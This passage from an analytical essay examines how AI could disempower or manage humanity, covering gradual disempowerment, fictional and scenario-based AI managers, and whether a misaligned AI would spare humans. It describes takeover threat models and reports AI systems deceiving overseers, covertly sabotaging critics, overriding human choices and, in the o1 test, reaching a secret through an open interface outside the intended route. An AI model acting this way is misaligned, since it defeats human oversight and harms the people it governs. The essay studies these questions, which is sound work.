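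Kulveit and colleagues cite her work, but their scenario doesn't require a crash. The usual measures of success, such as GDP growth and punctual trains, could improve while people lose influence, which makes the process harder to notice. There may also be no single day on which humanity loses control.

### When disempowerment becomes permanent

A slow loss of influence is a catastrophe on the scale of extinction only if people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore sets two conditions for permanent human disempowerment: humanity must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining that influence. A large, healthy and prosperous population could meet both.

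Delegation alone meets neither. People routinely hand over decisions but keep the power to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Suppose a country lets an AI run its pensions. Parliament can tell it to favour poorer pensioners, require a human hearing before any payment is cut, or give the job back to a government department. As long as those powers work in practice, the country has only delegated the running of its pensions, even if no member of parliament understands the calculations.

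The powers can decay while the law stays the same. The department's staff retire and nobody replaces them. Eventually only the AI can interpret the records, and the government needs its help to design any successor. Parliament's power to take the job back is now doubtful. But the loss isn't permanent if the country could train new staff over ten years, and failing to recover by a particular date wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent needs to explain why every such repair would fail.

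The article separates the two conditions with two quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. The other is a probability:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful human agency, and the superscript $c$ means the loss does not happen. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the chance of avoiding that loss once the process is under way. A country under military occupation is a rough analogy for low influence with good prospects of recovery. A comfortable democracy that is dismissing the last people who know how to run its institutions may have more influence today but worse prospects. Neither $H_{\text{agency}}$ nor $Q_{\text{agency}}$ has a calibrated scale, and $H_{\text{agency}}$ does not measure how influence is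 divided among people.

The argument for gradual disempowerment has to establish a lot to meet these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues give detailed reasons to expect human influence to fall, but their case that the loss would be permanent is thinner. It rests mainly on the feedback between institutions and on automated policing being able to stop a revolt.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most developed criticism of the feedback argument, which is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe with little organised opposition, whereas people facing earlier disruptive technologies smashed machines, founded movements and fought over who would benefit. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812,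 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

Jedlička expects societies to split. People whose living depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who have lost work or autonomy. The European Union, China and the United States would also diverge, because their laws and labour protections differ. In one possible result, which he calls a "social singularity", people react to the mere expectation of a technological breakthrough strongly enough to redirect AI development, so a forecast of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

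The charge that the scenarios contain only harmful feedback is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss checks and balances at length and then argue that they may fail. But they say little about how a conflict would unfold. The objection applies to their later claim that losses in different domains will reinforce one another until disempowerment is global and irreversible. It doesn't challenge their account of why institutions have served people, and even depends on it, since a revolt works best when the rulers need the rebels.

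The example of the Luddites doesn't fully support either side. It shows that people resist, but Jedlička himself notes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. In the tax example, a strike by a tenth of workers succeeds in the early years and fails later, so the timing of resistance may matter more than its strength. Differences between countries could help if one found a better arrangement and others copied it, but they could also do harm, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

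### Owners and voters

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if human wages disappear, the income would by default go to the people who own the machines, who could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition among copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition gives owners a reason to stop supervising their AI systems, but it gives them no obvious reason to hand the income over to those systems.

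Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but he doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and if their AI systems were aligned, those systems could truthfully warn them that they were about to lose their power. The group is small enough to negotiate, and its members deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

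This is a strong objection to the final step, from badly aligned institutions to the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. In the tax example, the workers' lost leverage has partly passed to the shareholders of the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that ownership is less secure than it looks. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, however, so the example doesn't show that humanity as a whole would lose power. A better reply is that shares have value only if courts and police enforce the owners' claims. If those institutions are automated and owners can neither inspect nor replace them, owners may be in much the same position as everyone else.

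People who own nothing can take little comfort from Davidson's objection. In Bales's terms, humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator rules, but the dictator's subjects might be no better off than if no human did.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to organise AI agents into "A-corps", considers whether A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might distort AI systems' behaviour less than people's, since an AI may have no clear sense of leisure and so no wish to work less. Governments could use the revenue to support people who lose their jobs.

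This objection challenges the claim that deliberate human influence must weaken as human work becomes less necessary. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moved elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it loses some of its capacity to exercise that judgement, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest what AI systems decide. This mechanism is plausible, but voters wouldn't necessarily let the loss go that far. An electorate that saw the problem in time could pay for human expertise it didn't strictly need, much as countries keep reservists in peacetime. The objection is therefore strongest early on, while officials can still carry out what voters decide.

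### Would a loyal AI for everyone help?

Davidson also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such an assistant could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its user who would lose from it. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposed remedies, along with mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and ways to measure how much influence people still have. But they insist that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

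One reason is that good advice to each person can add up to a bad result for all of them. Suppose ten towns compete for a data centre. Each town's AI correctly advises that the town will lose the project unless it cuts taxes, so all ten cut them. One town gets the data centre, and all ten have less money for schools. Loyal AIs might instead negotiate a pact against tax cuts, but it would hold only if enough towns joined and none could gain by breaking it. The disagreement is partly over whether capable AI representatives would make such agreements easier to reach or only make everyone better at competing. No experiment has settled this at the scale of a society.

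Whom an AI serves also matters. A benefits agency's system may follow the agency's targets faithfully and serve neither the claimant nor the minister. So the objection works better against the claim that people won't see what is happening, or won't be able to respond, than against the claim that institutions will stop needing them.

Davidson adds that a moderately misaligned world may not last. Millions of AI systems could spend years improving alignment, and each advance could help them make the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of takeover, or they might lack any motive to help. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this lack of motive, because such systems wouldn't obstruct better oversight, but he allows that moderate misalignment could persist. He also builds a version of the opposing case that he finds more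 convincing than he expected. In it, people choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, companies compete to supply such assistants, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. These assistants give users what they ask for, so whether they count as aligned depends on whether alignment means satisfying people's immediate wishes or protecting interests they would recognise on reflection.

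### Management without a manager

Relative disempowerment could look much like life in the second city, with low crime, working public services and no way for residents to change how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the more extreme outcome to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

Unlike a farm, a society that has been gradually disempowered may have no one in charge. In the second city, one AI decides to keep the hospital wing open, and residents can at least ask it why. After gradual disempowerment, the wing might stay open because AI systems run by an insurer, a ministry and a builder each responded to the others. No one would have planned the result, and residents may have nobody to appeal to.

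There would also be no one whose purpose was to look after the residents. A manager that cares about people has a reason to keep the water running when it becomes expensive. Competing systems may have no such reason, so the same process that made residents comfortable could later leave them unable to afford water. But many systems with no common plan might be easier to reform one at a time than a single ruler determined to stay in charge, as long as people still knew how to run them.

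## Ways an AI might manage or contain people

Gradual disempowerment may leave no one in charge, but most stories about life under machines include a manager. They describe in more detail than the philosophical arguments do how it would get people to comply, what it would forbid and whether anyone would notice. Stories aren't evidence of what AI systems will do, but they are useful here because a writer describing a character's ordinary day has to settle practical details, such as whether the character is allowed to drive.

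### Kept like horses and dogs

On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler applied the new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. Machines were improving much faster than animals, and people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, so he concluded that people were building their own successors. He thought humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

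Butler expected people to live comfortably under the machines. They would continue to exist, would even improve, and would probably be better off than in their "wild state". Machines depend on people to build, fuel and repair them and to recycle the worn-out ones, so he thought they would treat people as well as a sensible farmer treats his animals. This kind of management needs no orders, and Butler thought it had already begun, because the number of men who spent their lives tending machines was growing every day.

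This reassurance lasts only while machines depend on people. Butler wrote that machines would need people until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off, although people were working towards it. AI agents that help to build their successors are a step towards this, but people still run the power stations and chip factories. The comparison with farming is also less reassuring than it sounds. Butler claimed that eating meat had done far more for the happiness of animals than against it, which may be true of a flock as a whole but doesn't help the sheep chosen for slaughter.

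The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if people can't do this, their servitude has already begun. This is too strict as a test of who is in charge, because people can depend on something, such as a town's drains, without being governed by it. Butler may not have meant his warning literally. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*. In a letter to Charles Darwin, catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he explained that he meant the novel's chapter on machines only to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

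### Guarding people from harm

The managers in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) are small black robots called humanoids. Unlike Butler's machines, they need nothing from people. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

They take over the town of Two Rivers without violence. Williamson follows Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, through the first days:

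1. The humanoids offer every home a free trial.
2. They ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service, and they deposit a large sum at the local bank to cover their obligations.
3. Underhill's business collapses. A customer wants her money back, the bank refuses him another loan, and one of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work.
4. Humanoids appear behind the counter of the drugstore, in the lorries and, "temporarily", in the police.

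When Underhill runs a red light, a humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that police will be unnecessary once everyone is "completely supervised". Much of this resembles the gradual replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each customer makes a reasonable purchase. But here one mind has planned the replacement, and when Underhill tries to decline the offer, a humanoid tells him he has no choice.

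The restrictions have no obvious limit. The Kirkus review of a later edition of *The Humanoids* describes a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. The humanoids also prevent suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who resist so that they can live happily. One patient is the humanoids' inventor, who designed them after a war destroyed his planet. He made sure that no human could misuse them, which also meant that no human could correct them. He tries to destroy their central brain and fails, and after surgery he remembers nothing of his past and says he is happy.

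The Prime Directive contains three instructions that can conflict, and guarding people from harm always takes priority. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that must prevent harm can always find something else to prohibit. The surgery raises a different problem: an AI whose goal is to make people happy can change the people themselves instead of improving their circumstances, and this may be easier. If it does, their contentment is no longer evidence that it treats them well.

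The story also relies on impossible physics. A single brain 109 light years away controls every humanoid through signals that travel at infinite speed. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) notes that a real signal can cross the Earth and return in about a tenth of a second, roughly the timescale of human thought, so one AI could closely supervise a planet of people. At Williamson's distance, a robot using light-speed signals to ask whether Underhill may drive would wait 218 years for the answer. An AI that ruled several star systems would have to leave such decisions to local systems, and it would then have its own control problem, because those systems might stop following its goals.

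### Managers that nobody notices

The humanoids wear name plates and introduce themselves, but the managers in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) hide what they are doing. In the book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", giant computers called the Machines plan the economy of each of the world's four regions. Wars have ended. Officials regard the Machines as advisers, and one official says his region could do without its Machine, which he calls a labour-saving device. The Machines can't force anyone to follow their advice.

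Then small things start to go wrong. The steel industry produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, discovers that men involved in each case belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, tells him he is mistaken in two ways.

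First, ignoring the Machines achieves nothing, because they learn how far each executive tends to stray from their advice and allow for it. Suppose the best output for a steelworks is 990 tonnes and its manager always makes 10% more than he is told to. The Machine tells him to make 900, and he overrules it and makes 990, the best output. In general, if someone habitually exceeds instructions by a fraction $d$, the Machine divides the best output by $1 + d$.

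Second, the Machines caused the errors on purpose, to create just enough trouble to remove their opponents from influential positions. The canal's chief engineer had protested that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time, but nobody believed him, and he left the project. None of these men is ruined, because the Machines may harm an individual only minimally, and only to protect a greater number. When Byerley asked about the errors, a Machine replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks that an explanation exists but that hearing it would make people unhappy, which counts as harm.

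This makes the three cities harder to tell apart, because under Asimov's Machines a conflict between the residents and the AI stays hidden. The vote to close the hospital wing never happens, because the councillor who would have proposed it has been offered a better job elsewhere. An investigator would have to look for a pattern, for example by checking whether the AI's opponents have worse careers than similar people who support it. Byerley has only a handful of cases, and Calvin admits her theory is a guess.

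Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and war. But people have learned to manage some of those forces, for instance by forecasting storms and regulating banks. The Machines would notice any similar attempt to manage them and counter it, for example by getting the person responsible demoted.

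### The managed scenarios in *Life 3.0*

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve possible futures described in Tegmark's book. Eight fall outside managed coexistence. In "conquerors", AI systems get rid of people, and in "descendants", they replace people who have come to see them as worthy heirs. In "enslaved god", humans keep a superintelligence confined. In "libertarian utopia", which is close to partnership, property rights keep the peace between superintelligences, ordinary humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds running on computers). "Egalitarian utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans research towards superintelligence. In "reversion", people give up modern technology, and in "self-destruction", humanity dies out from other causes before building a superintelligence.

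In the other four, people live under an AI or within limits that it sets.

| Scenario | What the AI wants | What people can't do | Whether they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Human happiness, with a feeling of control | Little that they would notice | Many doubt that it exists |
| Benevolent dictator | A well-run society | Break its strict rules | Everybody knows |
| Zookeeper | To keep some humans | Live as anything but exhibits | They know and lament it |
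| Gatekeeper | To prevent a second superintelligence | Build one | Perhaps only those who try |

The protector god preserves people's *feeling* of control over their destiny rather than the control itself. To do this, it has to stay hidden and limit its help. It could nudge a chemist towards a new drug, but people would become suspicious if every cancer disappeared overnight. Some patients would therefore die of diseases it could have cured, so that everyone else could keep believing that medicine is a human achievement. Asimov's Machines have the same reason to stay hidden, but they also use their position to get rid of opponents.

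Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that the AI runs society, and most people approve. In the book, it divides the world into sectors for different tastes, such as religion, art or pleasure. People can choose which sector to live in, so they have many options for how to live, but they have no say in who makes the rules.

The gatekeeper seems the most modest of the four. It aims to prevent a rival AI while interfering as little as it can, and it has no particular interest in anyone's health or happiness. Yet in Conn's summary, technological progress is stymied forever and helper robots are kept slightly below human intelligence. A narrow prohibition can have wide effects if much other research leads towards the forbidden thing. For example, a drug company might be stopped from developing a more intelligent program to design medicines.

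A summary of the book on the website Innovation Vista lists the zookeeper among the scenarios in which a "friendly" AI chooses to coexist with humans. The people in the enclosure would probably not call the AI friendly, since it can want people to exist without wanting them to live well.

### When people stand behind the machines

A society can appear to be run by machines when people are still in charge. *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft chapter by the historian Michael Bess (2018), contains two fictional accounts of life in the twenty-second century among robots called Synthias. The robots outperform people in many fields but still obey authorised humans.

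A retired aircraft engineer narrates the first story, set in 2114. Every citizen receives a comfortable income, education and health care are free, and the engineer has taken up painting. The Freedom Party controls the Synthias, which gives it control of all military force. Its opponents may hold rallies and complain on the radio, but there are no real elections. Some of them, whom the engineer considers ungrateful, say the party is a façade and the machines make the decisions.

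The narrator of the second, set in 2119, works for the United Nations, which holds the Synthias in trust for all humankind. National delegations take turns on the levels of the Security Council, where they debate the robots' proposals and usually find them sensible. The robots devise most laws and military decisions this way. The narrator used to find this demoralising, and he still insists on making his own coffee, though the household robot makes it better.

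The two worlds are materially very similar. Both have a basic income, and in both the Synthias catch people who try to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. But a single party controls the robots in the first world, while many governments share control in the second. Bess thinks that everything in the first world depends on the character of those who control the machines. He finds some hope in the fact that the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world. He also expects people to judge the first world by what they have lived through. A hundred-year-old woman in China who remembers the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century might find it acceptable, while a Swedish woman of the same age would probably call it despotism.

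Neither world is managed coexistence as long as the Synthias obey, but citizens can't easily check whether they do. The UN investigator doesn't mention the council ever rejecting the robots' advice. This could be because the advice is always good and the council is free to refuse it, or because the council has lost the ability to refuse. The council could test this by turning down a proposal now and then, which would be informative unless the robots had planned for it, as Asimov's Machines would have.

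### Wards, pets, reserves and containment

Scenarios in which an AI holds the final say fall into four kinds, based on whose good the management serves, how much it restricts people, whether it alters them and whether they can see it.

| Kind | Whose good it serves | How much it restricts | Whether it alters people | Whether people can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | The managed person's | Anything from almost nothing to almost everything | Sometimes, if the aim is contentment | Varies |
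| Pet | The AI's | Whatever interferes with keeping them | Probably, over generations | Usually |
| Reserve | The survival of humanity, or a sample of it | Little inside the boundary, but people can't cross it | No, since that would defeat the purpose | Usually |
| Containment | Whoever the forbidden act would threaten, perhaps only the AI | A few kinds of act, strictly | No need | Perhaps only when someone tests the limit |

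The most useful way to sort these arrangements is by whose good they serve. Visibility is the least useful, because the conspicuous humanoids and the hidden Machines both treat people as wards. But visibility still matters a great deal, since people can't object to a manager they don't know they have.

#### Wards

A ward is someone whose guardian decides for them, for their own good. The humanoids, Asimov's Machines, the protector god and the benevolent dictator all treat people as wards, though people's lives under them differ greatly. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a gentler version in which AI systems would have something like a mother's instincts. His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the only good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also argued that an AI with such instincts wouldn't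 want to remove them, even if it could rewrite its own code, because it wouldn't want its children to die.

A baby has limited power over its mother. Its crying gets it fed, but it doesn't choose the food or the house it grows up in. Human mothers also expect their children to become adults and make their own decisions, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. A lot would therefore depend on what sort of mother the superintelligence was. Williamson later traced the feeling behind his story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, frightened by the dangers outside, kept him in a crib for too long. He loved the people who confined him, so he couldn't hate them.

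#### Pets

A pet's owner may be just as kind, but keeps the animal for the owner's sake. Butler's horses and dogs are pets in this sense, although they work in return for food and shelter. *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk recently repeated his long-held view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors". He has also backed technology that would boost the human brain with computing power, so that people keep an advantage.

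Labradors have their temperament because people bred them for it, and a keeper with enough time could do the same to humans. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an extreme version in the ending where an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The AI later engineers human-like creatures that resemble us about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in something like offices, read reports on what the AI is doing and enthusiastically approve all of it, which satisfies some of the drives the AI acquired in training. This is extinction rather than managed coexistence because no actual people have survived, even though a visitor might report that the AI constantly consults its humans.

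#### Reserves

The manager of a reserve wants its inhabitants to stay as they are, so it has no reason to breed them for obedience or operate on their brains, and it may leave them alone for long periods. Tegmark's zookeeper is the clearest case. It shows that the manager can succeed by its own standards even when the inhabitants are miserable, as long as enough of them survive. The manager may also need far fewer than eight billion people. Bales's case of AI systems that leave humanity the Earth and take the rest of the Milky Way is like a very large reserve with a hands-off owner. But if people there can defend themselves and govern their own planet, the AI doesn't have the final say over how they live, and the arrangement resembles a reserve only in having a boundary.

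#### Containment

A containing AI prevents particular acts. The gatekeeper prevents only one, the creation of a rival. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a broader version called the "Sysop", short for the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be a superintelligence that acts as a kind of operating system for the physical world. It would stop people from violating one another's rights, much as a shared computer can stop one user from deleting another's files, and otherwise leave them free. Later proposals for a "night-watchman" AI resemble it.

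The Sysop and the humanoids would both stop Underhill from running over a pedestrian. If he wanted to race alone on an empty track, the humanoids would take away his keys, while the Sysop would let him take the risk. This difference separates containment from strict guardianship quite well, but someone still has to define a violation of another person's rights, and parents who refuse medical treatment for a child would soon test that definition.

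### A nanny that fits two kinds

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed whether humanity should build an "AI nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would contain people by preventing them from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would make them its wards by helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel didn't regard such rule as ideal. In an earlier essay he had tentatively preferred an AI free to improve itself over an AI dictator devoted to stability.

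One way to classify the nanny is to ask how much of its management would remain if one of its purposes were removed. By this test, it is mainly a containing AI that also provides care. It would still watch the laboratories if nobody were ill or poor any more, but most of its surveillance would lose its justification if people discovered a safe way to build superintelligence. Goertzel's design also supports this classification, because it requires the nanny to hand power to a more capable AI within 200 years. The humanoids would be classified differently, because they would go on supervising people even if nobody could ever build a rival.

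The result is less clear when the two purposes conflict. Suppose a research project could cure a fatal disease but would also teach its scientists how to build the forbidden AI. A pure gatekeeper would stop the project and ignore the patients, while a guardian concerned only with the patients would let it continue. The nanny could instead stop the project, find the cure itself and hand out the pills without explaining how they work. The patients would recover, which would make the containment easier to accept, but people would depend more on the nanny because the scientists would never learn how to make the pills.

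Goertzel's design also includes a safeguard that the four kinds don't capture. The nanny should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The nanny itself would work out what people would oppose, whereas a binding vote counted by people would give them part of the final say. Asimov's Machines could have passed the same test by concluding that most people, if they understood everything, would be glad not to have been told.

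## Whether an AI in control would keep humans alive

Humans kept as wards, as pets or on a reserve have all survived the AI's rise to power. Their survival is easy to explain if the AI's makers designed it to look after people, as the inventor of Williamson's humanoids did. It is less obvious why a misaligned AI that took power to pursue its own goal would leave anyone alive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

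Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of omnicidal futures covers only cases in which everyone or nearly everyone dies. People may still survive for a time in these cases, as they do in one where two AIs govern them. An AI could therefore spare people during a takeover and kill them later.

The argument that a misaligned AI would spare people has four premises:

1. Keeping people alive would cost a powerful AI a tiny share of its resources.
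2. An AI will pay a tiny cost if it has even a slight reason to.
3. It will probably have such a reason. It might care about people a little, want to learn from them or trade with them, or think that killing them is risky.
4. It won't have a stronger reason to kill them.

The main participants largely agree on the first premise. They disagree about the AI's motives and about whether the fourth premise holds early on, before the AI is secure.

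### What it would cost

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts the price of the gap at about half a billionth of the Sun's output. The figure is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

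$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

Here $r$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is among those most convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, so both sides accept the number.

The gap has to follow the Earth, which is easy if the collectors are separate satellites that can move aside. A rigid shell would need an opening all the way round the Earth's orbit. That opening would take up a fraction $r/d$ of the shell, or about four parts in 100,000, which is over 90,000 times as much as the moving gap.

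Keeping people alive without sunlight would take far less energy than leaving Earth its sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would sustain all of humanity. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output of roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, but even a thousand times as much power would be only about two parts in a trillion.

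The AI might also want the Sun itself as material for computers. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Leaving a gap in the collectors would not help people if the AI took the star apart. To keep people alive, it would have to leave the Sun alone, giving up one star in a galaxy of at least a hundred billion, or provide heat and light some other way.

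For an AI deciding whether to keep humans alive, the delay may matter more than the lost sunlight. Rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate long before a Dyson sphere was finished. Slowing down to prevent this would put a few more galaxies out of reach, because distant galaxies are receding. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

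| What the AI provides | Approximate cost | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| A fixed opening round the whole orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's output |
| 100 watts for each of eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| A liveable Earth (Greenblatt) | Probably under 10⁻⁹ | Everything AI systems could eventually reach |
| People only as digital copies of their brains (Greenblatt) | Perhaps 10⁻¹² | Everything AI systems could eventually reach |

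Christiano compares this with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

These figures are for a patient AI. If an AI cares much more about this year than about the distant future, a month's delay could deprive it of far more than a millionth of what it wants. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal, because the reward for a takeover comes late.

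### Why a small cost might go unpaid

Yudkowsky was answering the argument that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, to give you $77.18. That is the same fraction of Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he won't send it to a stranger for no reason. An AI that cares about people could support them even in a small solar system, so what matters is whether it cares, not how large the solar system is.

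This is consistent with the second premise, because it already requires a reason. But it shows that the cost calculation is not enough on its own.

Trade is one possible reason for an AI in control to keep humans alive. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

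| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. This calculation leaves out Freedonia's option to seize Sylvania's land and make the hot dogs itself. Ricardo's law assumes that the workers will go on existing and compares ways of using them. It doesn't guarantee that a worker produces more than the cost of keeping him alive. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but for many of them that work was no longer worth the price of their feed.

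Bales replies that an attack invites retaliation and trade doesn't. This is a good argument if people can still hurt the AI, but a weak one in the case Soares has in mind, where the AI can build a better worker out of the same materials.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, started a new copy of the program and had the copy print the secret o1 was meant to steal. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence, and that a company would replace an easygoing AI with a more profitable one.

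The agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 are better evidence of persistence than o1, but neither case shows the broadly scoped goals that Bales's argument needs. Yudkowsky answers that training may leave an AI with a hundred different desires, and that only one of them has to be the kind that more energy can always satisfy slightly better. This is plausible, but it is a claim about systems nobody has examined yet.

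### Keeping people for what they know

An AI might keep people because they could turn out to be useful. *Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter that asks a future AI to spare humanity, written in the hope that it will end up in training data. A destroyed species is hard to bring back, so the AI might want to keep its options open. If $k$ is the cost of keeping people, $r$ the cost of recreating them and $p$ the chance that the AI will ever need them, keeping them pays when

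$$k < p \times r$$

With $k$ as low as the table suggests, even a small $p$ might be enough. But an AI that has scanned people's brains and stored their DNA can recreate them with few resources, so $r$ falls too. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a rebuttal of such pleas, accepts that some of the arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive now. A few thousand people in a laboratory would preserve most of the information.

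Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, make a similar reply in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that an AI that valued interesting minds could build more interesting ones from the same matter, and that an AI that valued its own history could keep a digital record of how our atoms used to be arranged. The most plausible way they see for humans to survive depends on such records. Aliens with their own superintelligence might one day buy a copy and run the people in it for the aliens' own purposes.

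Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, is more hopeful. Van Belle starts from how people treat animals and asks what principles a sentient superintelligence might hold towards less sentient beings. One is insurance, under which the AI would protect older species because they might have irreplaceable qualities, such as experiences that need a biological body. Another is precaution, under which it would protect a creature when unsure how much that creature can feel. Under a third, which Van Belle calls "recurprocity", an AI might treat people well in the hope that its own, more advanced successor will treat it well.

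Van Belle has high confidence in all three, but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports them. The comparison with conservation is also weaker than it looks. People who protect wildlife evolved alongside it, depend on the same air and water, and often find it beautiful, whereas a misaligned AI may have none of these ties. Conservation also usually protects species rather than individuals. By that standard, a park that culls half its deer to save the rest has succeeded, as Tegmark's zookeeper would have. People would fare badly if an AI closely copied how they treat animals. British restaurants still serve lobsters, for example, even though the country's animal welfare law recognises them as sentient.

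A further problem for recurprocity is that people show little sign of treating chickens better now that they are building something that may surpass them. If the hope of good treatment by a successor were a strong motive, they should have started to. Van Belle also lists, again with high confidence, the principle that a superintelligence would put its own needs before those of less sentient species.

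### A trace of kindness

The longest argument about motives took place in 2023, in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring at least slightly that whatever weak creatures exist get what they want.

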